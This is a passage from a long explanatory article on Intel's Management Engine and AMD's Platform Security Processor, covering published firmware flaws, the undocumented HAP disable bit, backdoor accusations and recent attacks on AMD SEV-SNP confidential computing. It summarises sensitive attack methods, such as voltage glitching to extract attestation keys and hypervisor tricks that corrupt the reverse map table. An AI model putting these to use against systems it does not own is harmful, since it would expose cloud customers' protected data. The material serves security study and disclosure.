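The same line of research has since extended to SGX, Intel's technology for isolating parts of a program in enclaves. In 2024, Ermolov's team claimed to have obtained an SGX key. Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted and that only four old platforms were vulnerable to the method. On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) said that this key decrypts an individual device's SGX key and confirmed that the issue affects SGX on Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh. Intel said it would update its attestation service for those chips.

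This qualifies Intel's 2020 statement that the boot ROM flaw leaves SGX almost unaffected. Positive Technologies explains that the engine and the main cores read their secrets through a shared fuse controller. Debugging modes also apply across the chip. A failure in either the engine or the main cores can therefore help an attacker against the other, even when the engine is formally outside the enclave's trusted computing base. Intel adds that TDX, its technology for protecting whole virtual machines, is not affected. That is true but is little evidence of TDX's strength, since TDX first appeared on much later server processors.

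### Advisories of 2025 and 2026

Intel continues to find and repair flaws in the engine. In August 2025 Intel (2025) published a high-severity advisory that covered the engine on PCs, its server version and AMT, with possible consequences that included higher privileges for an attacker. The advisories of 2026 are milder:

- In February, Intel (2026) disclosed that someone on the network could disable AMT without logging in, with a score of 8.7, and that a privileged local user could read data from the engine's kernel.
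- In August, Intel (2026) reported another network attack of this kind, scored at 8.2, on chips from the Skylake generation of 2015 to recent Core Ultra processors.
- On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in both PC and server firmware, CVE-2026-6726, that could let a privileged local user alter data. It scored 6.8.

Intel credits its own employees with all of these 2026 findings. None of the three advisories describes a flaw that lets an outsider take over the engine through the network, as the 2017 bypass did with AMT. Intel still issues firmware for chipsets more than a decade old, which is longer support than many devices receive.

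### What attackers have done

There is a little public evidence of attacks on the engine's software. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the AMT login bypass to its list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities in January 2022, according to the US vulnerability database, NVD. In a February 2025 assessment, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2017-5689* (2017), CISA rated exploitation as active and the attack as one that criminals could automate. Someone has therefore used the flaw, though the rating does not establish who or how often.

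Microsoft reported in June 2017 that the espionage group PLATINUM had used AMT's serial channel. The group did not need a flaw to do this. Threatpost listed government agencies, defence contractors, intelligence agencies and telecommunications companies among the group's targets and described the technique as the first known abuse of a chipset by such a group.

PLATINUM's file-transfer tool worked only if AMT and its serial feature were already on. According to an article carried by MacSurfer, Microsoft was unsure how the group had met that condition. PLATINUM used a documented function against the owner's wishes. The case shows that an attacker can exploit the engine's separation from the operating system, but it is not evidence of a backdoor.

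In February 2022 an unknown person began leaking the internal chats of the Conti ransomware gang, and the firmware-security company Eclypsium analysed them. Eclypsium's *Conti Targets Critical Firmware* reports that the gang was sending the Management Engine malformed messages to find undocumented commands and new flaws. The gang wanted to use the engine to rewrite the computer's start-up firmware and install an implant in system management mode, where the operating system could not inspect it. The chats indicated that Conti had working proof-of-concept code about nine months before the report.

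Eclypsium was concerned about old flaws on neglected machines. It found no new flaw in the chats and no confirmed use of the code on a victim, but 72.3 per cent of devices on one company network still had flaws that Intel had covered in a single earlier advisory. Some of those flaws could be exploited over the network. About half of the firmware update images Eclypsium examined also let the engine write to the part of flash that holds the start-up firmware. Eclypsium sells products that look for such problems, and one network is a small sample, but the figures suggest that many owners never install the engine's updates.

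### Whether the flaws are evidence of intent

There is some basis for suspecting that a flaw was planted. The US National Security Agency's 2013 budget request included a project to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and IT systems, and a deniable backdoor would look like an ordinary mistake.

But honest programmers also produce buffer overflows and faulty comparisons, so finding them in a large body of firmware is little evidence of intent. A flaw suggests intent only if it has some feature that is more likely in a planted weakness than in an accidental one. These three have few such features. Anyone could use the login bypass, including rivals of whichever government might have requested it, and it was easy to find once people knew to look. The security company Tenable rediscovered it after Intel's announcement, before the researchers who first found it had published the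 details. Exploiting the unsigned-code flaw usually required access to the flash chip, and the boot ROM flaw was so unstable that the researchers who found it struggled to use it.

Intel would also have little reason to plant the flaws. It could use its signing key to deliver a spying module as an update, without leaving a hole for a rival to discover. A deliberate flaw would be more useful to someone who lacks that key, such as an intelligence agency with a programmer inside the company. No evidence has emerged that any of the three flaws was planted this way.

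CVE-2026-6726, one of the August 2026 flaws, has an innocent explanation that outsiders can partly check. Records listed with HP's *Intel Chipset Firmware August 2026* (2026) place the error in the reference code for TPM 2.0, a sample implementation that an industry group provides to many companies. AMD published a notice about errors in that code on the same day. Such an error can reach Intel's firmware without a conspiracy inside the company, although a saboteur could in principle target the shared code.

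The more serious accusation concerns a function Intel designed on purpose. The boot ROM normally blocks access to the chip's secret keys before other firmware runs, but Positive Technologies found that it leaves them accessible to a component called the Intel Debug Launch Module. Positive Technologies calls this "a real backdoor". It argues that Intel's engineers could extract the keys from any machine they had local access to, and perhaps remotely through a firmware update, and then decrypt disks whose keys the engine's TPM protects. It advises against using that TPM with disk-encryption products such as Microsoft's BitLocker.

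Positive Technologies has never seen the module, which is not part of the firmware that Intel distributes, but believes Intel uses it to diagnose hardware failures. Its research established that the capability exists. Under Zdziarski's definition, a diagnostic tool that stays in Intel's laboratories is not a backdoor, but it would become one if it were secretly sent to a customer's machine. An owner cannot tell whether that will happen.

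The same researchers offer an innocent explanation, which they call speculative, for the weakness that gave them the generation-wide key. They suggest that Intel's hardware engineers adopted a cryptographic design from another company and that the firmware developers misunderstood its protections. The developers then chose the unsafe storage mode, although the safe one would have worked.

### Whether their discovery shows that outsiders can police the engine

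Outsiders found all three flaws, which lends some support to the opposite inference, that the engine is open enough to police. Intel paid Ermolov and Goryachy a bounty within about a month of their report and credited them by name. Writing for Intel in *Breaking the Root of Trust*, Bryant (2026) says the company encourages outsiders to try to break its platforms and uses the results to strengthen them. A planted flaw in widely distributed firmware would carry some risk of exposure.

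This policing is also slow. The login bypass lasted seven years. In late 2017, Ermolov and Goryachy counted only one earlier flaw in twelve years that had let anyone run arbitrary code on the engine. Much of what outsiders know about version 11 came from a few people at one company.

Outside researchers got their best look at the engine by exploiting its flaws, which let them copy the boot ROM and attach a debugger. Fixing each flaw also removes the access it gave them. Positive Technologies believes that newer chips share the weak key storage, but says this would become critical only if someone found a new way to run code on their engines. Without one, outsiders can examine the newest engines less thoroughly than the old ones. Published research also covers firmware that everyone receives, so it would not reveal a signed image that Intel sent to a single customer.

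Repairing these flaws also requires trusting Intel. All the firmware fixes described here arrived as new code signed by Intel, usually through the computer's manufacturer, and the owner could read little of it. After the 2017 repair, machines also had to use Intel's software to obtain new attestation keys before they were fully functional again. An owner who distrusts Intel can refuse the update and keep a flaw that criminals know about, or install it and accept code that might contain something worse. Rollback protection, which stops attackers from restoring vulnerable firmware, also stops owners from returning to an older version that independent researchers have already analyzed.

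## The High Assurance Platform bit and how it has been read

Owners who would rather not depend on Intel's updates might want to switch off the Management Engine, but Intel offered the public no way to do this. It had, however, built an undocumented setting called the High Assurance Platform (HAP) bit, which is stored in a computer's flash chip and halts most of the engine early in start-up. Intel added the bit for a customer that was evaluating a security programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and researchers found it in 2017. Some people take it as a sign that American agencies were careful with their own machines. A Chinese association with close ties to the state is among those who believe it points to NSA access to all other computers with the engine.

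### How Positive Technologies found the bit

Computer makers have to choose some of the engine's settings, so Intel gives them programs for preparing and writing the contents of the flash chip. Intel does not release these programs to the public, but copies circulate on the internet. Positive Technologies extracted many configuration files from them. One file contained a field named "reserve_hap" with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable".

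A web search linked that name to a trusted-computing programme of the NSA. The researchers set the bit to see what would happen. The computer started, but the diagnostic program MEInfo reported "Alt Disable Mode", a status that puzzled them, and the engine no longer responded to commands or to requests from the operating system. They traced the status to the engine's bring-up module, worked out what the module was doing, informed Intel and published their account on 28 August 2017.

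Intel confirmed the link to the programme, saying that equipment manufacturers had requested the change to support a customer's evaluation of High Assurance Platform. Intel said the modifications had gone through "a limited validation cycle" and were "not an officially supported configuration". The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* reports that Intel sent it the same statement. Intel did not name the customer or say how many machines used the setting, and it does not appear to have publicly announced support for the setting since.

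The term "kill switch" is misleading here because it usually means a way for someone other than the owner to disable a chip remotely. The HAP bit stops the engine but leaves the computer working, and setting it requires access to the flash chip. The engine did once have a remote kill switch, which Intel sold openly as an anti-theft service. *Intel ME*, a conference talk by the hobbyist reverse engineers Skochinsky and Corna, explains that the engine could lock a stolen PC when it received a "poison pill" message signed by Intel. On some machines the message could arrive over a 3G mobile connection. The owner had to enrol the machine and pay for a subscription. Intel removed the feature from version 10 of the engine and closed the service in 2015.

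### What still runs when the bit is set

The bring-up module starts the engine's other processes and acts on the HAP bit. At power-on, it reads the startup reason from the power controller and then selects a mode. HAP is one of several service modes, including ones for recovery and firmware updates. In HAP mode, the module still initialises the hardware and Boot Guard as usual until the BIOS signals that main memory is ready.

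At that point, normal operation would continue with the remaining processes. In HAP mode, the module instead enters a loop and leaves it only when the power controller sends a message, for instance when the user wants to restart or shut down the machine.

Five pieces of Intel's code still run on every start when the bit is set: the boot ROM, the small loader that follows it, the kernel, the system library and the bring-up module. Positive Technologies concluded that the bit protects against flaws in every module except these five.

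The team had several reasons to believe that the engine really stops. It had read the compiled code. When it deleted critical modules from the firmware and set the bit, the engine did not crash, presumably because it never tried to load them. The team also found nothing in the loader, kernel or system library that could take the engine out of HAP mode. It relied on the replacement code in pre-release firmware for its analysis of the boot ROM, and believed the two to be practically identical.

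Intel's advisory SA-00086 of November 2017 covered a flaw that let researchers run unsigned code. The flaw was in the bring-up module, which runs even when the HAP bit is set. Ermolov and Goryachy had reported it to Intel about two months before they published their account of HAP mode. When they warned in August that the mode did not protect against errors at earlier stages, they already knew of one such error but had not made it public.

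The same advisory covered overflows in AMT, the remote-administration program. Setting the bit does block those, because AMT then never starts. The table's entries for these overflows and for the three serious flaws that Intel disclosed between 2017 and 2019 are based on the same reasoning.

| Flaw | Where it was | Whether the bit blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| AMT login bypass, May 2017 | AMT's web server | Yes |
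| AMT overflows in SA-00086 | AMT | Yes |
| Unsigned-code flaw in SA-00086 | Bring-up module | No |
| Boot ROM flaw, 2019 | Boot ROM | No |

The bit is most useful against attacks that arrive over the network through AMT. It is much less useful against someone who can write to the flash chip, because they can clear the bit with the same access an owner uses to set it, without exploiting a flaw.

The bit also offers little protection against Intel, because the owner has to trust Intel's signed firmware both to obey the bit and to report the "Alt Disable Mode" status accurately. A malicious version with a valid signature could ignore the bit and still show the engine as off, though nobody has reported such a version.

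In HAP mode, the bring-up module also sets a bit in Boot Guard's policy, but Positive Technologies could not determine what the bit controls. *HAP AltMeDisable bit* (Corna, 2018) describes it as selecting an alternate Boot Guard mode whose effect was still unknown that January. An owner who turns off most of the engine this way may therefore also be changing Boot Guard's protection without knowing whether the change strengthens or weakens it.

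### me_cleaner and independent confirmation

Hobbyists had been cutting down the engine's firmware for about a year before anyone outside Intel and its customers knew of the HAP bit. They started from a warning by the Libreboot project that a PC with a version 6 or later engine would shut down after 30 minutes if the boot ROM found no validly signed firmware. In September 2016 Trammell Hudson erased the first four kilobytes of the engine's region on a ThinkPad X230. The laptop started, reported bad firmware and was still running hours later. Over the following week he found that he could delete most of the rest.

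Nicola Corna turned this discovery into me_cleaner, a Python program that removes as much of the engine's firmware as the computer can do without. Intel signs each partition of the firmware separately, but the table listing the partitions has only a checksum, so anyone can delete entries from it. Corna removed every partition except the essential one, then removed modules from that partition and tested whether the machine still started. On engine versions 6 to 10, two modules were enough, including the bring-up module, which switches off the 30-minute timer. This reduced a 5-megabyte image to 84 kilobytes. Version 11 needed four modules, and the image shrank from 6.6 megabytes to 330 kilobytes.

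Deleting code and setting the bit both halt the engine after it has initialised the hardware, but in different ways. Without the bit, a stripped version 11 engine halts more or less by accident. Positive Technologies found that me_cleaner had deleted a settings file, and that the bring-up module disabled itself when it could not read the file. This would not happen on server firmware, where the relevant setting is always on, or on the low-power variant, which ignores that setting. Setting the bit puts the engine into a mode that Intel designed, which commercial BIOSes handle better. Corna recommends trying both methods together first.

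Deletion lets a suspicious owner read the flash chip with an external programmer and confirm that AMT and its network software are gone, which is better evidence than a status message from the engine. The four remaining modules and the boot ROM are still Intel code.

According to Skochinsky and Corna, disabling the engine also disables overclocking, AMT, copy protection for video, parts of SGX and the engine's built-in TPM. A failed attempt can leave the computer unable to start, and some machines automatically restore the deleted code.

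Other sources support Positive Technologies' finding, which matters because the company is Russian and the United States sanctioned it in 2021, accusing it of supporting Russian intelligence. Corna had identified the same four essential modules by trial and error some weeks before the company published its analysis. Igor Skochinsky then found a similar setting, the AltMeDisable bit, on the previous generation of engines. On a laptop of that generation, setting the bit changed the reported status from an image failure to a message that the engine was disabled. Volunteers reported that me_cleaner worked on most PCs from Intel's Nehalem generation to Coffee Lake, and Intel confirmed the origin of the HAP bit. The claim that the engine has no way out of the loop depends more heavily on Positive Technologies' analysis than the other claims do.

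### Machines sold with the engine disabled

Small computer makers soon used the discovery to market their machines. Purism (2017), which makes laptops for privacy-minded buyers, announced in October that the engine in its Librem models was "completely and verifiably disabled". "Completely" was an overstatement, since the start-up code still had to run, and Purism's own announcement described removing the engine entirely as the next step.

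System76, which sells Linux computers, followed at the end of November by promising firmware updates for recent models. It had reason to worry about depending on an unsupported setting. *System76 to disable Intel Management Engine on its notebooks* (Nistor, 2017) quotes its appeal to Intel to "retain the ability for device manufactures and consumers to disable the ME".

In December 2017, PC Perspective (2017) reported that Dell's website offered three models, two of them rugged designs, with the option "ME Inoperable, Custom Order" for about $20. Dell replied that it had listed the option publicly by mistake. It said it had been disabling the engine in the factory "for a number of years" for commercial customers who asked, but had not offered this to the general public because it could also disable other functions. Dell did not disclose the method. Carikli (2017) guessed that it used the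 HAP bit in *Hardware vendors offering systems with Intel ME disabled*, a message to the mailing list of the open-source firmware project coreboot.

The bit has outlasted me_cleaner's original approach. In *ME_Cleaner and new CPUs*, a thread on Purism's forum, a contributor who prepares the company's firmware says that he sets the bit by hand and that me_cleaner "hasn't been used in years". He reports that the bit still works on 11th- and 12th-generation processors, although its position has varied by product since the 10th generation. A participant in another thread there, *Any use of ME-Cleaner on i9 14th gen CPUs*, says that setting the bit is the most an owner can do on recent chips. A modified me_cleaner on GitHub, updated in March 2026, lists corrected positions for the bit on 8th- to 14th-generation processors. Intel has evidently kept the mechanism through many redesigns, which suggests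 that some customers still want it, but owners continue to rely on hobbyists to find the bit.

### Why a government customer would want the engine off

The least dramatic explanation is that a cautious customer did not want to run code it did not need. Positive Technologies believed that Intel had designed the mechanism for government agencies, which commonly want fewer side channels through which a computer could leak secrets. An agency that does not administer its computers through AMT gains little from a hidden processor with a network connection, and would want the engine off even if it knew of no flaw and had planted none. Three months earlier, EFF, which did not suspect an NSA backdoor, had asked Intel to give the public a similar switch.

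If this explanation is right, the bit proves that someone working with an NSA programme considered the engine a risk worth removing, but not that the NSA went on to use the bit. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Computer Vendor System76 To Disable Intel ME Firmware* lists the NSA among those disabling the engine, but Intel's statement mentions only an evaluation.

A more critical view accepts all of this but objects that Intel had a way of reducing a risk, let some customers use it and did not tell the rest. A reader of LWN.net, commenting under *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode (Positive Technologies)* (2017), called it reprehensible that Intel had not published tools for turning the engine off. The bit is good evidence for this criticism, and Dell's statement strengthens it. A large customer could ask its supplier for a machine with the engine disabled, which ordinary buyers did not know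 existed.

Intel had a reasonable excuse for not supporting the setting generally, since it breaks functions that many buyers use and Intel had done only limited testing on it. That does not explain why Intel left it undocumented, when it could easily have added a manual entry with a warning. This complaint is about unequal treatment, though, and it holds whether or not the engine contains a backdoor. Dell's account also makes the exemption look less like a government privilege, because Dell's customers for the option were commercial.

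The most serious suspicion is that the NSA could enter other people's machines through the engine and wanted the bit to protect its own machines. Skochinsky and Corna thought this unlikely. They pointed out that Intel had created the engine for remote administration and later added functions that benefit from a separate processor. They also asked why the government would need to request the bit if it controlled Intel.

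An agency with a secret way into the engine would have good reason to switch the engine off on its own systems, because a rival might discover the same way in. One LWN reader argued against the NSA's involvement on the grounds that the agency must protect its own systems and would not be the only one able to exploit flaws in the engine. Another reader called him naive. The NSA would have the same reason to want the bit whether it had planted a weakness, found one or merely feared one, so the bit's existence is little evidence for any one of these over the others.

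The way the bit works narrows the suspicion somewhat. A backdoor in the boot ROM or the bring-up module would remain on the NSA's own machines even with the bit set, so the bit would protect only against a backdoor in the later modules, which researchers can unpack from the flash chip and read. Positive Technologies reported no backdoor in those modules in 2017, so inferring a backdoor from the bit requires further evidence, such as an internal document or a modified firmware image.

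### The Chinese accusation of October 2024

On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a security review of the products Intel sells in the country. A Reuters report carried by CNN (2024) describes the association as an industry group with close ties to the Chinese state. Besides the Management Engine, the full text of the call, published by the Shanghai news site Kankanews, covers flaws in Intel's main processors, crashes of its 13th- and 14th-generation desktop chips, remote-management controllers on servers, and Intel's conduct over Xinjiang and Taiwan.

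The heading of the section on the engine accuses Intel of secretly planting backdoors, but the body is more careful. It explains what AMT lets a remote administrator do and mentions the login bypass of 2017. It describes the HAP bit as a hidden switch that the NSA is suspected of setting up, and notes that Intel's official documents do not mention it.

The association's main argument is that if the NSA uses the bit to turn off its own engines while every other Intel processor runs one by default, the agency has an ideal environment for surveillance, in which it alone is protected and everyone else is "running naked". Reuters summarised the accusation more strongly, as a claim that the systems in all Intel processors are vulnerable to NSA-created backdoors.

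Most of the facts are correct, but the text leaves out several that weaken the inference. It does not mention Intel's explanation that equipment makers had requested the bit. It repeats Damien Zammit's claim that users cannot disable the engine, just before describing a switch that disables most of it. Zammit made his case before the bit became public, and Softpedia shows that it rested on the secrecy of the code, the strength of its signature and the lack of any way to audit it. Since August 2017 the switch has been available to anyone, including Chinese agencies, willing to risk an unsupported change. The NSA's circle had an advantage while the bit was secret, but by 2024 the bit had been public knowledge for seven years.

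The association's claim that the engine's security rests mainly on Intel's own assurances is better supported. The association had also called Intel the largest beneficiary of American chip subsidies, and buyers outside the United States gained another reason for concern when the US government later acquired a 10 per cent stake in the company. Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns shareholders that the US government's 10% stake could hurt company's international sales* reports that Intel told investors the stake could damage its business abroad. The stake does not give the government Intel's signing keys, but it makes it harder to argue in Beijing that the company is independent.

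Intel replied the next day without addressing the bit or the engine. DoNews' *Accused of having product network security risks, Intel Corporation responds* (2024) reports Intel as saying that it had operated in China for nearly 40 years, obeyed the law wherever it worked and had always put product security first. Intel also promised to clarify any concerns with the authorities. Repeating its 2017 explanation would have answered the specific charge better, but it would also have confirmed to a Chinese audience that the bit was connected with an NSA programme.

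The association could not order a review itself, because that power belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Geopolitechs's *China's cybersecurity association calls for national security investigation of Intel products* (2024) explains that such reviews consider both technical weaknesses and the risk that supplies will be disrupted for political reasons. In 2023 the regulator ruled that the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a review, and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. Trivium China's *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024) describes the procedure as a tool of political pressure. No formal review of Intel appears to have become public. Beijing made a similar accusation against Nvidia in 2025.

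Chinese government buyers have moved away from Intel anyway. The Chinese news portal 中华网's *近年来首次！中直机关笔记本采购清一色国产芯片* (2026) reports that all ten lots in a September 2026 laptop purchase for central Communist Party bodies and the national legislature specified Chinese processors. In 2025, four of the sixteen lots were for Intel or AMD. The article describes the change as part of a drive for technological self-reliance and does not mention the Management Engine. The change is also hard to attribute to the association's accusation. Silicon UK's *Intel Denies Chinese Claims Of Security Issues* notes that reports of guidelines to phase Intel and AMD out of Chinese government computers had appeared in March 2024, seven months before the association published its text.

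## AMD's Platform Security Processor

Buyers who choose AMD to avoid Intel's Management Engine still get a management processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP). AMD introduced it in 2013 and later renamed it the AMD Secure Processor, though many researchers still use the old name. The PSP is a small Arm core on the same silicon as the main x86 cores. It has its own memory, which the x86 cores can't read, and runs firmware that only AMD can sign.

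*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes how a recent AMD server starts. The PSP runs first and sets up the memory controllers and the routing of memory requests. It then wakes one x86 core, which runs the computer maker's firmware and starts the other cores. *All You Ever Wanted to Know about the AMD Platform Security Processor* (Buhren and Eichner, 2020) reports that the PSP can access all of main memory, as well as a control network inside the chip that holds the settings of components such as the memory controllers and the power manager.

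AMD's chips give each request on their internal network a privilege level from 0, the highest, to 7. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports finding these levels in AMD's published source code. The PSP has level 0, the processor's microcode has level 2, and ordinary software, including the hypervisor, has level 7.

### Why AMD's enclaves depend on the PSP

Judging by Intel's documents, the Management Engine appears to be outside the trusted computing base of TDX. The trusted computing base of AMD's equivalent, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), includes the PSP. The PSP manages each virtual machine's memory encryption key, measures the machine at launch and signs the attestation report. Anyone who takes over the PSP can read the virtual machine's memory and produce a valid report for it.

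The first version of SEV, from 2016, encrypted memory, and the SEV-ES extension also encrypted the processor's registers. Neither stopped a hostile hypervisor from rearranging memory it could not read. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives the example of a program with its password check on one page of memory and a function that always reports success on another. If the hypervisor swaps the two pages, every login succeeds.

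SEV-SNP, the current version, prevents this with a reverse map table, which records the owner and expected address of every page. The table takes up about 0.4 per cent of main memory. The PSP writes the table's initial contents and later makes the changes that the hypervisor is not allowed to make.

A launch under SEV-SNP goes roughly as follows:

1. The hypervisor reserves memory for the table and asks the PSP to turn on SEV-SNP. The PSP checks that the x86 cores all have the required settings, then fills in the table.
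2. The customer sends the cloud provider an initial image of the virtual machine. The image arrives unencrypted, so it must not contain secrets. The customer's data stay on an encrypted disk, and the provider does not have the key.
3. The hypervisor asks the PSP to create the virtual machine. The PSP gives the memory controller a new encryption key and records the launch policy, which includes whether the hypervisor may use debugging commands.
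4. The PSP encrypts the initial memory and measures its contents and layout.
5. The virtual machine starts on the x86 cores and asks the PSP for an attestation report through an encrypted channel. It can add up to 512 bits of its own data, which is enough for a hash of its public key.
6. The customer downloads the chip's certificate from AMD and checks the signed report, including the launch policy. If everything matches, the customer sends the disk key, encrypted to the virtual machine's public key.

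The hypervisor passes along most of these messages, but without the PSP's keys it cannot read the protected memory or sign a report. Dohrmann explains in *All Your Secrets Belong To Us* (2024) that the PSP also has to take part when the provider moves or deletes the virtual machine, and that the provider can update the SEV firmware while the server is running. A customer who checked a report at launch would therefore need a new one to learn which firmware is running a month later.

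### How researchers unpacked the firmware

Because AMD has published very little about the PSP's design, much of what outsiders know comes from a small group around Robert Buhren at the Technical University of Berlin. *Uncover, Understand, Own*, by Werling, Buhren and Eichner, describes how they started with an ordinary firmware update for a Supermicro server board. A BIOS for x86 processors should contain x86 instructions, but when they scanned the file, they also found Arm instructions.

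AMD had put the PSP's firmware in padding, outside the layout that the industry standard describes. The coreboot project's source code documented an earlier version of AMD's format, and the researchers used it to find a table that points to directories. These directories list each firmware file's type, address and size. The researchers published PSPTool, a program that extracts the files. AMD had signed the code on these early chips but not encrypted it.

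The team used a logic analyser to record the flash chip's electrical signals and see what the PSP does with the files. The PSP first read AMD's public key and its own operating system. It then paused for about 3.4 milliseconds, presumably to check a signature, before reading anything else.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, tested this by altering the files. When they changed the public key, the PSP stopped reading. When they changed the operating system, the PSP loaded a backup copy, and when they changed the backup too, the machine reset. They concluded that a boot ROM inside the chip performs the first check.

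The researchers learned more after finding flaws that let them run their own code on the PSP. AMD had left debugging messages in the firmware but removed the function that outputs them. The researchers supplied their own function, which sent the messages along the flash chip's wires, where the analyser recorded them. They also replaced the SEV program with a small one that accepted their commands. Finally, they built an emulator, which imitates the PSP on an ordinary computer. By 2020 it could run the boot ROM and the firmware stage that follows it.

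Programs on the PSP request services from its operating system through 76 system calls. Werling and colleagues mostly understood 30 of these and partly understood another 28, but could not explain the remaining 18. The programs they identified in the start-up sequence prepare the hardware and run SEV. The researchers did not identify a remote-administration program like Intel's AMT, and reported flaws but no deliberate backdoor. These findings are weaker evidence against a backdoor than the equivalent findings for Intel's engine, because so many calls remained unexplained.

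Newer chips were harder to examine because AMD encrypted the PSP's operating system and SEV firmware on its Zen 3 server processors, which appeared in 2021. The researchers could read this code only after they found a way to attack the boot ROM.

### The firmware TPM flaw and the CTS Labs disclosures

In September 2017, Cfir Cohen, a Google security researcher, reported a flaw in the PSP's firmware TPM, its built-in key store. The TPM program did not check the length of some certificate data before copying it. An attacker who supplied a malformed certificate could run code on the PSP and reach the secrets it protected. AMD prepared a firmware update for computer makers.

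The next disclosure caused a public dispute. In March 2018 the Israeli company CTS Labs announced several groups of flaws in AMD's products after giving AMD about a day's notice. Security companies usually give a vendor weeks or months to prepare fixes. Critics also suspected CTS Labs of trying to profit from a fall in AMD's share price.

CTS Labs had paid the security company Trail of Bits to check its findings. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirms that the demonstration code worked and gives the following causes and consequences:

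| Name | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Masterkey | An attacker could bypass the signature check on PSP firmware | The attacker's own firmware runs on the PSP |
| Ryzenfall and Fallout | Flaws in the commands that the PSP accepts from the x86 cores | Code runs on the PSP or in system management mode |
| Chimera | The chipset, a separate chip on the board, exposed unsafe functions | Code runs on the chipset, which can access main memory |

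Exploiting any of the flaws required administrator rights on the machine but not physical access. An intruder with those rights could use the flaws to hide from security software and survive a reinstallation of the operating system. Trail of Bits nonetheless saw no immediate risk to most users, because attackers would first need to do a lot of development work. It had advised CTS Labs to report the flaws through a CERT, a body that coordinates disclosures between researchers and vendors.

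CTS Labs also alleged that the manufacturer had put backdoors in the chipset's firmware and hardware. Trail of Bits confirmed the flaws and attributed them to simple programming mistakes, unclear security boundaries and too little testing. Its confirmation is good evidence that the flaws existed, but not that anyone planted them. AMD accepted the findings within about a week and promised firmware updates.

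### Two thefts of attestation keys

In 2019, Buhren and colleagues examined how a compromised PSP would affect SEV, which neither disclosure had covered. They studied Naples, the first generation of AMD's Epyc server processors. A flaw in how the PSP's operating system verified signatures let them install modified SEV firmware and use it to extract the private attestation keys of three processors.

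Someone with one of these keys could pretend that an ordinary server had SEV switched on. They could also pose as a legitimate destination when a provider moved a virtual machine, and then decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The key did not have to come from the server under attack. Modified firmware could also ignore the customer's ban on debugging and decrypt the virtual machine directly.

AMD fixed the signature check, but Naples chips accepted any firmware that AMD had ever signed, so an attacker could reinstall the old version. AMD told the researchers that it could not update the boot ROM but could change a fuse setting to make chips require a different signing key. The researchers looked at ten firmware images from five board makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Even a new signing key would not have helped against already extracted attestation keys, because each chip's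 attestation key lasted as long as the chip.

Buhren and colleagues proposed making the attestation key depend on the firmware version, and SEV-SNP has a scheme of this kind. Buhren, Jacob, Krachenfels and Seifert (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out the details. The chip starts from a secret *s* that comes from its fuses. For firmware version *v*, a number from 0 to 255, it applies a hash function *H* repeatedly:

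*s*(*v*) = *H* applied 255 − *v* times to *s*

Newer firmware receives a secret that the chip has hashed fewer times. It can hash that secret again to get an older version's secret, but older firmware can't compute a newer version's secret because nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash. The chip repeats this process for each component in the version list and derives the signing key from the final result. After a flaw is fixed, a customer can demand a report signed with the new version's key, which the flawed version cannot compute.

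The scheme assumes that the boot ROM works correctly. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues briefly lowered the chip's supply voltage while the ROM was checking AMD's public key, which made the ROM accept their key instead. They could then label their own firmware as version 255, the highest possible, and use it to obtain secrets from which they could calculate the signing keys for every firmware version. The equipment cost about $42. With suitable settings, the attack took an average of 13.5 minutes to succeed on a Zen 1 processor and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

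As proof, the team signed the title of their paper with the extracted keys, and anyone can check the signatures against certificates from AMD's server. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, a talk on the same work, Buhren and Jacob (2021) listed the available mitigations as "none" and suggested that later processor generations might include some.

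The attack needs physical access to a chip, but the attacker can buy one and then forge reports from anywhere. A state that hosts a machine for its rival could do this easily. The rival would have to rule out Zen 1 to Zen 3 chips or check the machine by some means other than its attestation report.

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues suggested deriving the key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive a key that matches no approved version. But every update, even one unrelated to security, would change the key.

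### Attacks on SEV-SNP in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks have mostly used software to exploit how the PSP interacts with the rest of the chip. The attacker is whoever runs the hypervisor, the party SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out.

RMPocalypse exploits a gap in the set-up of the reverse map table. Once complete, the table protects the memory it is stored in, but during set-up the PSP has to protect that memory by other means. Schlüter and Shinde found that the PSP blocks writes at the memory controller but not at the x86 cores. A hostile hypervisor can therefore leave a change in a core's cache, the small, fast memory beside the core. The change reaches the table after the PSP lifts its block, and one altered entry is enough to take control of the whole table.

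Once they controlled the table, the researchers switched on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of working, and ten attempts took at most 7.2 milliseconds. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. This worked because the PSP encrypts its record of each virtual machine but does not check it for alterations.

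SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the flaw a severity score of 6.0 out of ten. Such scores are lower for attacks that need high privileges, so they can understate the danger for enclaves, which are meant to protect data from a privileged operator. According to The Hacker News (2025), ETH Zurich, the researchers' university, described the attacker as someone with remote access.

Fabricked, the attack by Schlüter and colleagues, starts from the computer maker's firmware, which AMD does not count as trusted and the server did not verify. The researchers modified this firmware to change the rules for sending requests to attached devices. The chip applied those rules before the rules for main memory, so the PSP's writes to the reverse map table never arrived. The PSP still reported that SEV-SNP was ready, and the researchers could again forge reports and turn on debugging.

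BREAKFAST makes the PSP misuse its own privileges. The hypervisor maps the control registers of an internal component to an address in main memory, then has the PSP write to that address. The hypervisor cannot change the registers itself, but the PSP makes all such requests at level 0. Giersfeld and colleagues used this to turn off the check that keeps attached devices out of protected memory. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds.

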